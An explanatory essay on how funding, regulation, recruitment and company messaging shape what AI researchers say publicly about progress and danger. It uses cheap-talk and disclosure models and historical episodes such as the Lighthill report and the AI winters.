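# Incentives shaping what AI researchers say publicly about progress and danger

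## Who speaks about AI progress and danger, and what they stand to gain or lose

Much of what governments and the public know about the pace and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people who build, fund or study it for a living. What they say can affect their salaries, investments and reputations, as well as the laws on AI. In Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own research end to end. The next month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

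Incentives, a change in the facts, or two meanings of one phrase could explain the difference. Telling these explanations apart depends on what kind of statement the speaker is making, who the speaker is, and who is listening.

### Kinds of statement and kinds of speaker

Outsiders can test statements about what AI can do now if they have access to the system. Nobody can fully check timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, until the date arrives. Statements about danger are even harder to check, because they often concern events that have not happened and that a successful warning would help prevent.

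One interview can include a forecast, a description of current systems and a warning about risk. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, spoke to the news outlet Axios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, though speakers define it differently. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Hassabis kept 2030 as a central estimate but now thought 2029 possible. The article also noted that systems were not yet improving on their own, and quoted him on the risks of systems that might. An incentive could distort one of these claims without affecting the others, so a single verdict on whether Hassabis "hypes" AI would be of little use.

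The loudest speakers are the leaders of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point when technological change outruns human understanding. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also reported a similar claim from Elon Musk, as well as Anthropic's view that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Lab employees see the same unpublished results as their leaders, but they have less authority and more to fear from their employer.

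Academics depend on grants and on the respect of colleagues. Safety advocates, who argue that AI could do catastrophic harm, need donors, readers and legislators to take that possibility seriously. Sceptics doubt AI's capabilities, its danger or both, and a critic known for deflating hype risks that reputation by saying that a system works. The groups overlap. Many safety researchers work at frontier labs, and a critique of AI hype discussed below has three authors, one of whom works at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

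### Four pressures

Researchers who fear losing funding have reason to care most about what investors and grant-makers think. The News International reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. According to *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for spending on this scale. Analysts can punish a company that doesn't seem to believe in it. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis told institutional subscribers that things would only get worse for Google's Gemini models, because the company "lacks the religious conviction" needed to build self-improving AI. A lab leader who reads such a note learns that showing doubt can hurt the company's standing with investors, though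 the note does not show that any leader changed a statement because of it.

AI researchers have used bold language to attract funding since the field began. According to LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to win money for a summer workshop. But the need for funding also encourages caution. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that hype threatens researchers' credibility and with it their ability to attract funding, and the field has been through AI winters, periods when money and interest fell sharply. Researchers still lean towards bold claims, probably because the reward for a promise comes at once, while the penalty for breaking it comes years later and falls on colleagues too.

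A company that fears regulation speaks with legislators, regulators and courts in mind, since a new law could delay its product or make it liable for harm. The obvious response is to play danger down, or to stress that the science is unsettled and call for more study. But the company might also play danger up, because sounding worried can make it look like the responsible firm that regulators should consult, and rules it helps write may burden its rivals more. Safety advocates usually want such a law, and a frightening claim may help pass it.

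Some evidence suggests that it is too simple to say businesses play down AI risk in public to avoid rules. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied 348 organisations and individuals who both answered survey questions and submitted written comments when the European Commission consulted on its planned AI law in 2020 and 2021. They had a language model score each text for concern about safety and rights and for support for explainable AI, standardised the scores, and subtracted the same respondent's survey score. Business associations' texts scored 1.00 higher on average than their survey answers, whereas playing down risk should have made the texts score lower. Public authorities' texts scored 0.70 lower, and the gaps for academics and non-governmental organisations were too small to distinguish from zero.

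Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that firms may amplify concern to signal leadership on safety, while academics and campaign groups have more to lose by exaggerating. They are right not to treat the gap between texts and survey answers as proof of strategy. The model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was, and the two safety measures barely correlated across all respondents (0.03). Only 38 business associations took part, and they are not AI researchers.

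Labs also speak to a third audience, potential recruits, who are the relatively small number of people able to build frontier models. Ambitious researchers want to work where they expect the breakthrough to come, so a lab that hopes to hire them has reason to say that its progress is fast and its goal is near. Speaking openly about danger may attract recruits who want a careful employer, but it may also drive away those who conclude that the work should not happen at all.

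Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had resigned over Google's military contracts, and that staff who opposed a Pentagon deal described "emotional burnout". Google replied that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier and that more than 90% of people offered AI roles accepted them. Google is a party to the dispute, and its figures don't show which researchers left. A lab can keep its overall losses low and still lose the few people it most needs. Two weeks later, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving to found a startup that aims to automate machine-learning research.

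Unlike the other pressures, company messaging reaches researchers through their employer. The company picks a line for customers, journalists and shareholders, and staff who depart from it risk losing a promotion or their job. Some have also signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them from criticizing the employer. Whether the company would rather play progress up or down depends on what it needs at the time. Google had expected to ship its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, and in early September its website still listed the model as "coming soon". Fortune (2026) reported that, with the flagship late, Google began to cite the pace of its Flash model releases as a sign that it was at the forefront of recursive self-improvement. In a safety report, which is meant to show that a model is fit to release, a modest finding about self-improvement may suit the company better.

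### How researchers acquire a stake

Researchers can have a stake in how audiences respond to their statements, even if they never think about those audiences. The most obvious stake is their salary. Staff at frontier labs also often hold a large part of their wealth in their employer's stock, so they gain when investors expect rapid progress and lose when a scandal or a new law lowers the price. An employee with such stock who says that AI is advancing quickly may be reporting experimental results accurately, but the statement also supports the value of the shares.

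University researchers are less independent of the companies than their titles suggest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a 2020 finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point received money or awards from large technology companies, or worked for them. Because the measure counts old awards as well as recent salaries, it shows how common these ties are but not how much they influence researchers. The same work criticizes a paper on evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had commercial affiliations. Without that disclosure, readers lack a reason to examine the paper's argument more closely, though the omission does not make the argument wrong.

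Access may matter as much as money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the technology industry generates and controls the data scientists need to study its products, and is also a major funder of that research. An academic who needs a lab's computers, or permission to examine an unreleased model, has a reason not to antagonise the lab, even if the lab never asks for favours. Funding can also shape which questions researchers study. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more insular. This could be because the companies distort research, or only because they fund groups that were already prominent.

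People sometimes speak against their own interest. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* quotes an OpenAI employee on a coordinated global slowdown of AI capabilities: "i would likely press that magic button." This is some evidence of sincerity, but not much, because the button is hypothetical and someone who says they would press it gives up far less than resigning would.

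### Forms of distortion

Overclaiming means stating more progress or danger than the speaker's evidence supports, and underclaiming means stating less. The second term comes from Bowman, who used it for a habit among researchers who study language software. In ten analysis papers sampled from a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that examined a model newer than summer 2019. Other authors then cited the failures of old systems as though current ones shared them. Much of this was carelessness, but some researchers did it on purpose, perhaps hoping that stressing a system's limits would discourage companies from deploying it. Bowman thought this "strategic underclaiming" would backfire, because an operator who can see the system working will stop listening to the critic, even when the critic is right about its harms.

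Either error can come about in several ways, and only one of them is lying. Proving a lie requires evidence that the speaker believed the statement was false, such as an internal message that contradicts it. Selective silence can mislead without any false statement. In July 2023 Google pledged at the White House to publish safety reports for its major new models, but in spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google published the report some weeks later, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, by Kahn and Nolan, quotes an AI governance expert who called it "meager". Outsiders could not tell from the delay alone whether Google was hiding a problem or had finished the paperwork late.

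Vague wording can mislead even when every sentence is defensible. LaCroix and colleagues describe terms that have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one, so that a speaker can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when someone objects. One of their examples is "agent", which suggests to the public something that deliberates and chooses, but to an engineer may mean a program that generates text, calls other software and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. They add that this doesn't require an intention to deceive, since funders, journalists and conferences reward the exciting word whatever the speaker meant. "Recursive self-improvement" also has more than one meaning. Fortune explains it as a model that improves and optimises its own code, and The News International as AI that assists scientists in building its successors. A lab could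 truthfully claim recursive self-improvement in the second sense while being nowhere near achieving it in the first.

Motivated reasoning is harder to detect, because the speaker is sincere. People come to believe what suits them, for instance by accepting welcome results quickly and searching unwelcome ones for flaws. From outside, the resulting belief looks the same as a convenient belief formed on good evidence. Hiring makes the two even harder to tell apart by creating a selection effect, a bias that arises when those who speak differ from those who do not. People who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join a frontier lab, so its staff may hold views that favour the company even if it changed no one's mind.

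A motive alone cannot show that a statement is false. If a lab leader would announce rapid progress whether or not it had occurred, the announcement is weak evidence of progress, but it is not evidence that progress has stalled. Listeners have to look at the evidence behind it. Dismissing everyone with a stake would also leave few informed people to listen to, because stakes are common among critics as well as builders. Disinterested people can disagree too. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which grew out of a July 2025 expert workshop, notes that some observers see labs' use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

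Similar care is needed when a speaker revises a claim. Axios reported that Hassabis shortened his timeline because he had grown more confident that the leading labs were on the right technical path. That reason is drawn from evidence, but he gave it after appearing at Google's annual developer conference, where optimism helps the company's business. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, so Kavukcuoglu may have had information in late November that was not available for the October safety report.

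## What theory predicts when an expert has a stake in the answer

A legislator who hears a lab leader describe rapid progress usually knows that the speaker has something to gain. Since the early 1980s, economists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out what such a listener can still learn. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their models into two families. In cheap-talk models, the expert can say anything, true or false, and nobody can check it. In disclosure models, the expert has evidence that others can verify, and can withhold it but not fake it. Timelines and opinions about danger fit cheap-talk models better, while test results fit disclosure models better.

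### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the basic cheap-talk model. An adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not and sends a message about it. The decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both, but the message itself has no direct effect on either one's payoff. In the standard case, the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This number could represent how dangerous an AI system is, and the action could represent how strictly to regulate it. The decision-maker wants the action to equal the truth, while the adviser wants it to equal the truth plus a fixed amount b, the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted.

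Suppose the adviser's bias, b, is 0.1 and the truth is 0.5. If the decision-maker took messages at face value, the adviser would say 0.6 and get the action they wanted. A decision-maker who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every message, but then the adviser would do better to say 0.7. Each adjustment gives the other person a reason to adjust again, so the decision-maker can't believe exact numbers. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that full honesty in a single exchange is possible only if the bias is exactly zero.

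Less precise statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can credibly say "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The decision-maker responds with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees a truth of 0.25 wants an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so honestly says "low". The adviser would still like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would raise the action too much. The boundary falls at 0.3 because an adviser who sees that value wants 0.4, which is equally far from both actions.

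The same balancing at every boundary makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the lowest has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, according to Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*. This length must be positive, so the adviser can distinguish at most N intervals, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. When b is 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the adviser can distinguish at most two.

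Before any message, the decision-maker's average squared error is the variance of the truth, 1/12 or about 0.083. Two intervals reduce it to about 0.031. When b is 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible, and the decision-maker learns nothing from the expert.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Remaining variance | Share of original variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 19% |
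| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 100% |

These figures are for the most informative equilibrium. There is always another in which the adviser babbles and nobody listens.

In this model, the adviser's bias does harm by reducing the detail that reaches the decision-maker. The decision-maker is never fooled and still acts correctly on average, so this differs from the usual complaint that hype makes people believe false things. The lost detail also hurts the adviser. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) shows that the adviser's expected loss always equals the decision-maker's plus b squared, where b is the adviser's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser's expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the decision-maker knew the exact truth. The adviser would gain from a binding promise of honesty but has no way to make one,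 so even a self-interested lab could have reason to welcome outside checks on its claims.

In laboratory experiments reviewed by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, subjects conveyed less information as interests diverged, but often more than the model's equilibrium allows. One possible reason is that many people dislike deceiving others. *Truth and Deception* (2026) adds this dislike to the model. Its adviser profits when the listener's estimate is higher, but dislikes leaving the listener with a belief that differs from the adviser's own. Such an adviser behaves like one with an ordinary bias, which shrinks as the dislike of deceiving grows but never reaches zero. The model therefore predicts that even a scrupulous expert with a stake would give a range rather than an exact estimate.

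Audiences also differ in how well they understand incentives. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the adviser's role to eight language models, most of which announced the truth plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, but one who takes the number literally is misled. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe earlier work on credulous listeners, in which deception and inflated language play a large part. A bold claim about AI could therefore mislead a newspaper's readers while leaving investors who discount it well informed.

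### When silence is bad news

The best-known result about disclosure comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom imagined a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport any. Buyers respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

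Suppose that every lab gives its new model a safety test scored from 0 to 100, that all scores are equally likely, and that labs can publish their scores or withhold them. If no lab published, the public would assume an average score of 50, so every lab above 50 would gain by publishing. The public would then infer that the remaining labs had scored between 0 and 50, and assume an average of 25. Labs above 25 would now publish too, and this would repeat until only a lab with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by publishing.

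Milgrom's result requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the audience can tell when someone is withholding information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that when the audience cannot tell whether managers have any information, managers publish good news and withhold bad news, because their silence might only mean that they know nothing.

Suppose that half the labs in the example never ran the test, and the public cannot tell which. Labs that scored above about 41 now publish, and the rest stay silent. The public's estimate for a silent lab is also about 41, because the silent group includes both untested labs, whose models would average 50, and labs hiding scores that average about 21. Roughly 29% of the silent labs are hiding a bad result. The arithmetic is the same if half the labs have a score but cannot reveal it, whatever the score. An employment contract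 can impose the same restriction on an individual researcher.

Google's delay in publishing its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was ambiguous in the same way. If a rule required every lab to run a given test and publish the results by a fixed date, silence would be easier to interpret because the innocent explanations would no longer apply.

Silence is even harder to interpret when a speaker has several audiences. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) points out that a firm's preferences about disclosure depend on whether an investor or a regulator is listening. For example, a test showing that a model can do dangerous work might impress an investor and alarm a regulator. The post adds that a firm's uncertainty about its audience does not by itself stop the unravelling. Firms can still be ranked by how much they expect to gain from disclosure, so the audience can draw conclusions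 from silence.

### Honest experts who shade the truth

An expert with no stake in the answer may still distort their advice to avoid looking like someone who has one. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. The adviser sees imperfect evidence about whether the truth is 0 or 1 and reports it. The decision-maker knows that some advisers are biased and always want the highest possible action, but cannot tell which ones. After acting, the decision-maker learns the truth, revises their opinion of the adviser, and later asks for advice on another question.

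In an AI version of this model, 1 means that a system is dangerous and the biased adviser is an alarmist. In one of Morris's cases, the evidence is right three times in four and the biased adviser always says 1. Suppose the listener initially thinks a researcher is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist, and expects honest researchers to report what they see. If the researcher warns of danger, the listener's confidence that the researcher is honest falls from 50% to 43% even if the danger turns out to be real, and to 20% if it does not. Reassurance raises that confidence to 100%, even if the system later turns out to be dangerous, because an alarmist would never offer it.

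A researcher whose evidence points to danger therefore has to choose between giving good advice now and keeping influence over later decisions. This is true even of a researcher without vanity, since Morris's honest adviser cares about reputation only because it makes later advice count. If the later decisions matter enough, advice conveys no information in equilibrium. Honest researchers trying to look unbiased would offer reassurance so often that listeners would learn nothing from it, and it would not make the researchers look unbiased either.

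Which way experts shade their statements depends on which bias the audience suspects. A university researcher who fears the label "alarmist" has reason to understate danger. An employee of a frontier lab may have reason to express a worry they do not feel, to avoid being called a company shill. Morris also considered audiences that suspect biases in both directions. Experts can still be honest when only two messages are possible, but with a finer scale their messages cluster in the middle. A researcher who privately put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and a colleague who put it at 50%, might both find it safer to say 10%.

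Shading requires evidence that is what Morris calls "soft", meaning an expert's judgement that nobody else can verify. The model therefore applies more to timelines and risk estimates than to published test results, which others can check. Advisers are also less likely to shade their advice if they value telling the truth for its own sake, and concern for reputation can make a biased adviser more honest.

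Other experts worry more about looking ignorant than about looking biased. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) found that experts who want to appear well informed can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength. Such a forecaster could persuade an audience that AGI will come sooner than people think, but could not credibly convey how strong the evidence is.

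### How much to discount a statement

Listeners can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to allow for a speaker's interests. They start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

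A legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. A campaigner whose donations rise with public alarm would warn about the system 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not. The campaigner's warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the system is dangerous, so it raises the legislator's odds to 1.5 to 4, or a 27% chance. An engineer at the company that built the system, who could lose their job by speaking out, would warn 60% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. The engineer's warning is six times as likely if the system is dangerous, so it would raise the legislator's original odds to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance.

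The campaigner is more likely than the engineer to warn of a real danger, but the campaigner's warning is weaker evidence because the campaigner would often give it even if the danger were not real. The engineer's warning is a statement against interest, which is stronger evidence because people rarely make claims that hurt them unless they believe those claims.

Campaigners can also act against their interest, by not sounding the alarm. If the campaigner does not warn, the legislator's estimate falls from 20% to 6%. If the engineer does not warn, it falls only to 10%, because the engineer might have stayed silent out of fear. Morris's model has an extreme version of this asymmetry. With the figures used above, a warning raises the decision-maker's estimate of danger only from 50% to 58%, while reassurance, which no alarmist would give, lowers it to 25%.

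A statement against interest is better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right. An engineer who misunderstood the test results might risk their job over a danger that does not exist. If engineers often made such mistakes, they would warn almost as often about safe systems as about dangerous ones, and the likelihood ratio of a warning would fall towards 1.

Speakers can also go against their own interest strategically. In Morris's model, a biased adviser sometimes does so by giving honest advice in order to be believed later, chiefly when their reputation is neither very good nor very bad. Listeners also have to know what the speaker's interest is. A lab that calls its own technology dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, but the warning does the lab less harm if it also wins over regulators or recruits.

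### What the models leave out

The basic models have one expert, but governments hear from labs, academics and campaigners at once. Hearing from more experts can help. Kazıklı and colleagues cite models in which several advisers together reveal information fully, which a single biased adviser cannot do. But Vespa and Wilson (2016) note that consulting several experts also creates a new challenge for the decision-maker. It matters, for instance, whether the experts rely on the same evidence. If a second campaigner in the invented example warned after a separate investigation, the legislator's estimate would rise from 27% to 36%, but it should stay at 27% if the second campaigner only repeated the first.

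These models also leave out motivated reasoning, because they assume that experts see their evidence clearly and then decide what to say about it. A researcher who sincerely holds a convenient but mistaken belief might turn down a better job or stake their savings on it, so what they are willing to give up or risk will not reveal the mistake. The Bayesian method still works, since it requires only an estimate of how often such a person would say the same thing if it were false, but that estimate is hard to make when nobody has been able to check the person's past claims.

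The largest gap is that no method exists for converting a researcher's shares, salary or friendships into a value of b, the size of the bias. Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that everyone knows b, and its results are sensitive to it. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 can remove almost two-thirds of the decision-maker's uncertainty, while one with a bias of 0.25 can remove none. Blume and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which the decision-maker does not know how biased the adviser is. An unbiased adviser can then report low values exactly but not high ones, because a biased adviser would want the decision-maker to believe the value is high.

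Even the direction of an AI company's bias is uncertain, because the same company may gain by exaggerating danger to one audience and understating it to another. A legislator who assumes the company is exaggerating when it is understating the danger will lower an estimate that is already too low, and end up further from the truth than someone who took the company's claims at face value.

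## How broken promises and lost funding taught researchers caution

The need for funding has sometimes pushed AI researchers towards bold promises and sometimes towards caution. In the 1950s and 1960s, some forecast thinking machines within a few decades. By the 1980s, senior figures were warning colleagues that inflated claims could bring on an AI winter.

### Early forecasts

The first AI laboratories needed expensive computers and had little to sell, so they relied on a few large sponsors. Haigh (2023), a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It funded well-connected groups without formal competition and asked for no specific results. Haigh concludes that the field's health depended on persuading sponsors that spectacular success was close.

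Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made its best-known forecasts. In 1957 he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the original texts for a philanthropic funder and found the 1960 forecast less sweeping in context. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This qualifies his claim about jobs more than his claim about technology, and the technology took far longer than twenty years.

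Some colleagues objected at the time. The mathematician Richard Bellman called similar claims by Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell "magnificent" but "not scientific writing", according to the history site Technology's Stories. Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists had a duty to alert the world to what was coming. They may have been sincere, but their forecasts also appealed to sponsors.

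Simon was probably not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no forecast, and suggests that sceptics had less reason to write one. The surviving forecasts may therefore make the field look more confident than it was.

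Journalists added promises of their own. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which also called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald".

### The perceptron controversy

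In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a new device, the perceptron, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, write, copy itself and know that it existed. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Minsky, Simon and most other leaders of the field preferred symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes explicit rules for the machine to follow.

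In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing. The field's official history held that the proofs showed the whole approach was a dead end. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that this interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI had become an established institution with its own authorities and its own way of allocating resources.

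Symbolic AI had far more money than neural network research. Olazaran quotes a Navy research official on the gap between the Navy's support for Rosenblatt and ARPA's support for symbolic AI, according to KubeDojo's online teaching text *The Perceptron's Fall*. Symbolic AI researchers also trained the next generation. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, 2024) identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had earned doctorates under Minsky. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

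Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but researchers who took them to rule out more complex networks understated what those networks could do, as the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s showed. These researchers' laboratories stood to gain if sponsors agreed with them, but money may not have shaped their judgement, because people who doubted neural networks would have chosen symbolic AI anyway.

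### The Lighthill report

Britain provides the clearest case of a bad review followed by lost funding. In 1972 the chairman of the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his review and replies from people who knew the field.

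Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He found respectable progress in both, though often less than people had expected. Category B was a "bridge" between them, mainly building robots that imitated human abilities without doing useful work. Lighthill thought its results were even more disappointing and the reasons for doing it unclear. He also argued that only a worthwhile category B could hold AI together as a single field, so his criticism of it threatened the field as a whole.

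The academic establishment, including the Council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities.

The Council may have wanted a negative report before it commissioned one, although the usual account is that British researchers lost funding because they promised too much. The Royal Society (2025) cites the historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which found that the Council gave Lighthill a strong indication of the conclusion it expected. Haigh goes further, saying that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, whose researchers had been pressing for an American computer.

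Overclaiming still made the field easier to attack. In Haigh's reading of Agar, researchers had blurred the line between narrow achievements and general intelligence, which helped them make vast promises. Blurring the line also allowed a critic to discredit the achievements along with the promises by attacking the link between the achievements and general intelligence.

### Overstating a foreign threat

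In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, told Americans that the project was a major economic threat and that the United States needed "a kind of space shuttle program" in response. He was the leading promoter of expert systems, programs that imitate specialists by applying rules drawn from interviews with them, and he cofounded three companies.

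The campaign was a great success. In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles. According to Haigh, an industrial consortium formed to counter Japan gave one AI project more than $500 million. The Japanese project that prompted this spending had started with about 40 engineers on loan from computer companies. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by then the project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was describing its main goal as parallel processing, in which many processors work at once, rather than understanding language.

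Some American researchers apparently knew that the alarm was overdone. Jessica Taylor's essay *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) quotes a New York Times article from June 1992, when the project was ending. The article reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the project's scope and threat to get more government money for computer science.

That is unusually direct testimony about a motive, but the scientists were anonymous, were describing other people, and spoke after the project had disappointed. Feigenbaum may well have believed what he said. Haigh notes that he still insists a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a highly capable professional, even though there has long been no government programme to win by saying so.

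### Warnings from inside the field

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked fellow AI researchers for habits such as the "wishful mnemonic", which meant naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understood something. He was partly trying to protect the field. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, summarises the argument as a call to stop repeating mistakes caused by sloppy thinking so that AI would remain credible. McDermott published the paper in the newsletter of a computing society's AI group, where colleagues were more likely than sponsors to read it.

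In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in an interview that Muehlhauser quotes that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." The admission went against his own interest, since he shared the fault. By his account, researchers became cautious later, when money was plentiful and they had something to lose.

Two years later the field's main American conference held a panel on whether a "dark age" was coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, described a scenario in which, within five years, Strategic Computing collapsed, companies lost interest and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this prospect the "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers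 to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public."

Roger Schank of Yale admitted he had overpromised. When a colleague told him ten years earlier that he was claiming too much, Schank replied that he could probably do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He worried about large companies whose AI groups had little training. When those groups failed, he said, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, and academic research would suffer for other people's mistakes.

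John McDermott, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who had built one of the most successful expert systems, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He thought customers who got something useful, even if it was less than they had hoped for, would learn what the technology could do. He had found potential funders cautious, and often suggested a larger role for a system than they had in mind. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected government funding to continue and probably grow.

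The optimists were wrong about the money. DARPA gave up on its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing. The market for expert systems also collapsed.

### Whether hype caused the winters

If hype caused the AI winters, researchers had good reason to learn caution from them. Machine translation is the best example. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that computers had not yet translated general scientific text and would not do so soon, and American funding for the work largely ended.

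The American winter of the 1970s is much harder to attribute to hype, and Haigh denies that it happened. The computing society's AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the winter's darkest years, while the parent society grew by less than 50% over nearly a decade. Joining a society is easy, so these figures measure interest better than funding. But Nils Nilsson, another historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, found that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up, and he dated the start of a boom to about 1975.

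Some elite laboratories did lose money, but the cause was unrelated to promises about AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military was gaining too much power over university research, and in 1973 they barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh points out that researchers at those laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Their prominence may explain why people remember a hard time at a few institutions as the history of the whole field.

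Haigh accepts that a bubble of hype burst in the 1980s. But expert systems also failed to do what they were bought for, because companies that wanted to save on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the systems. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation, whose expert systems were the most famous, had 59 technical staff looking after them. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began with bold and disputed ideas and reached the market through startups, but which worked and made companies such as Oracle rich. Bold promises were therefore not enough to cause a collapse, although they made it worse by attracting many buyers whom the product could not satisfy.

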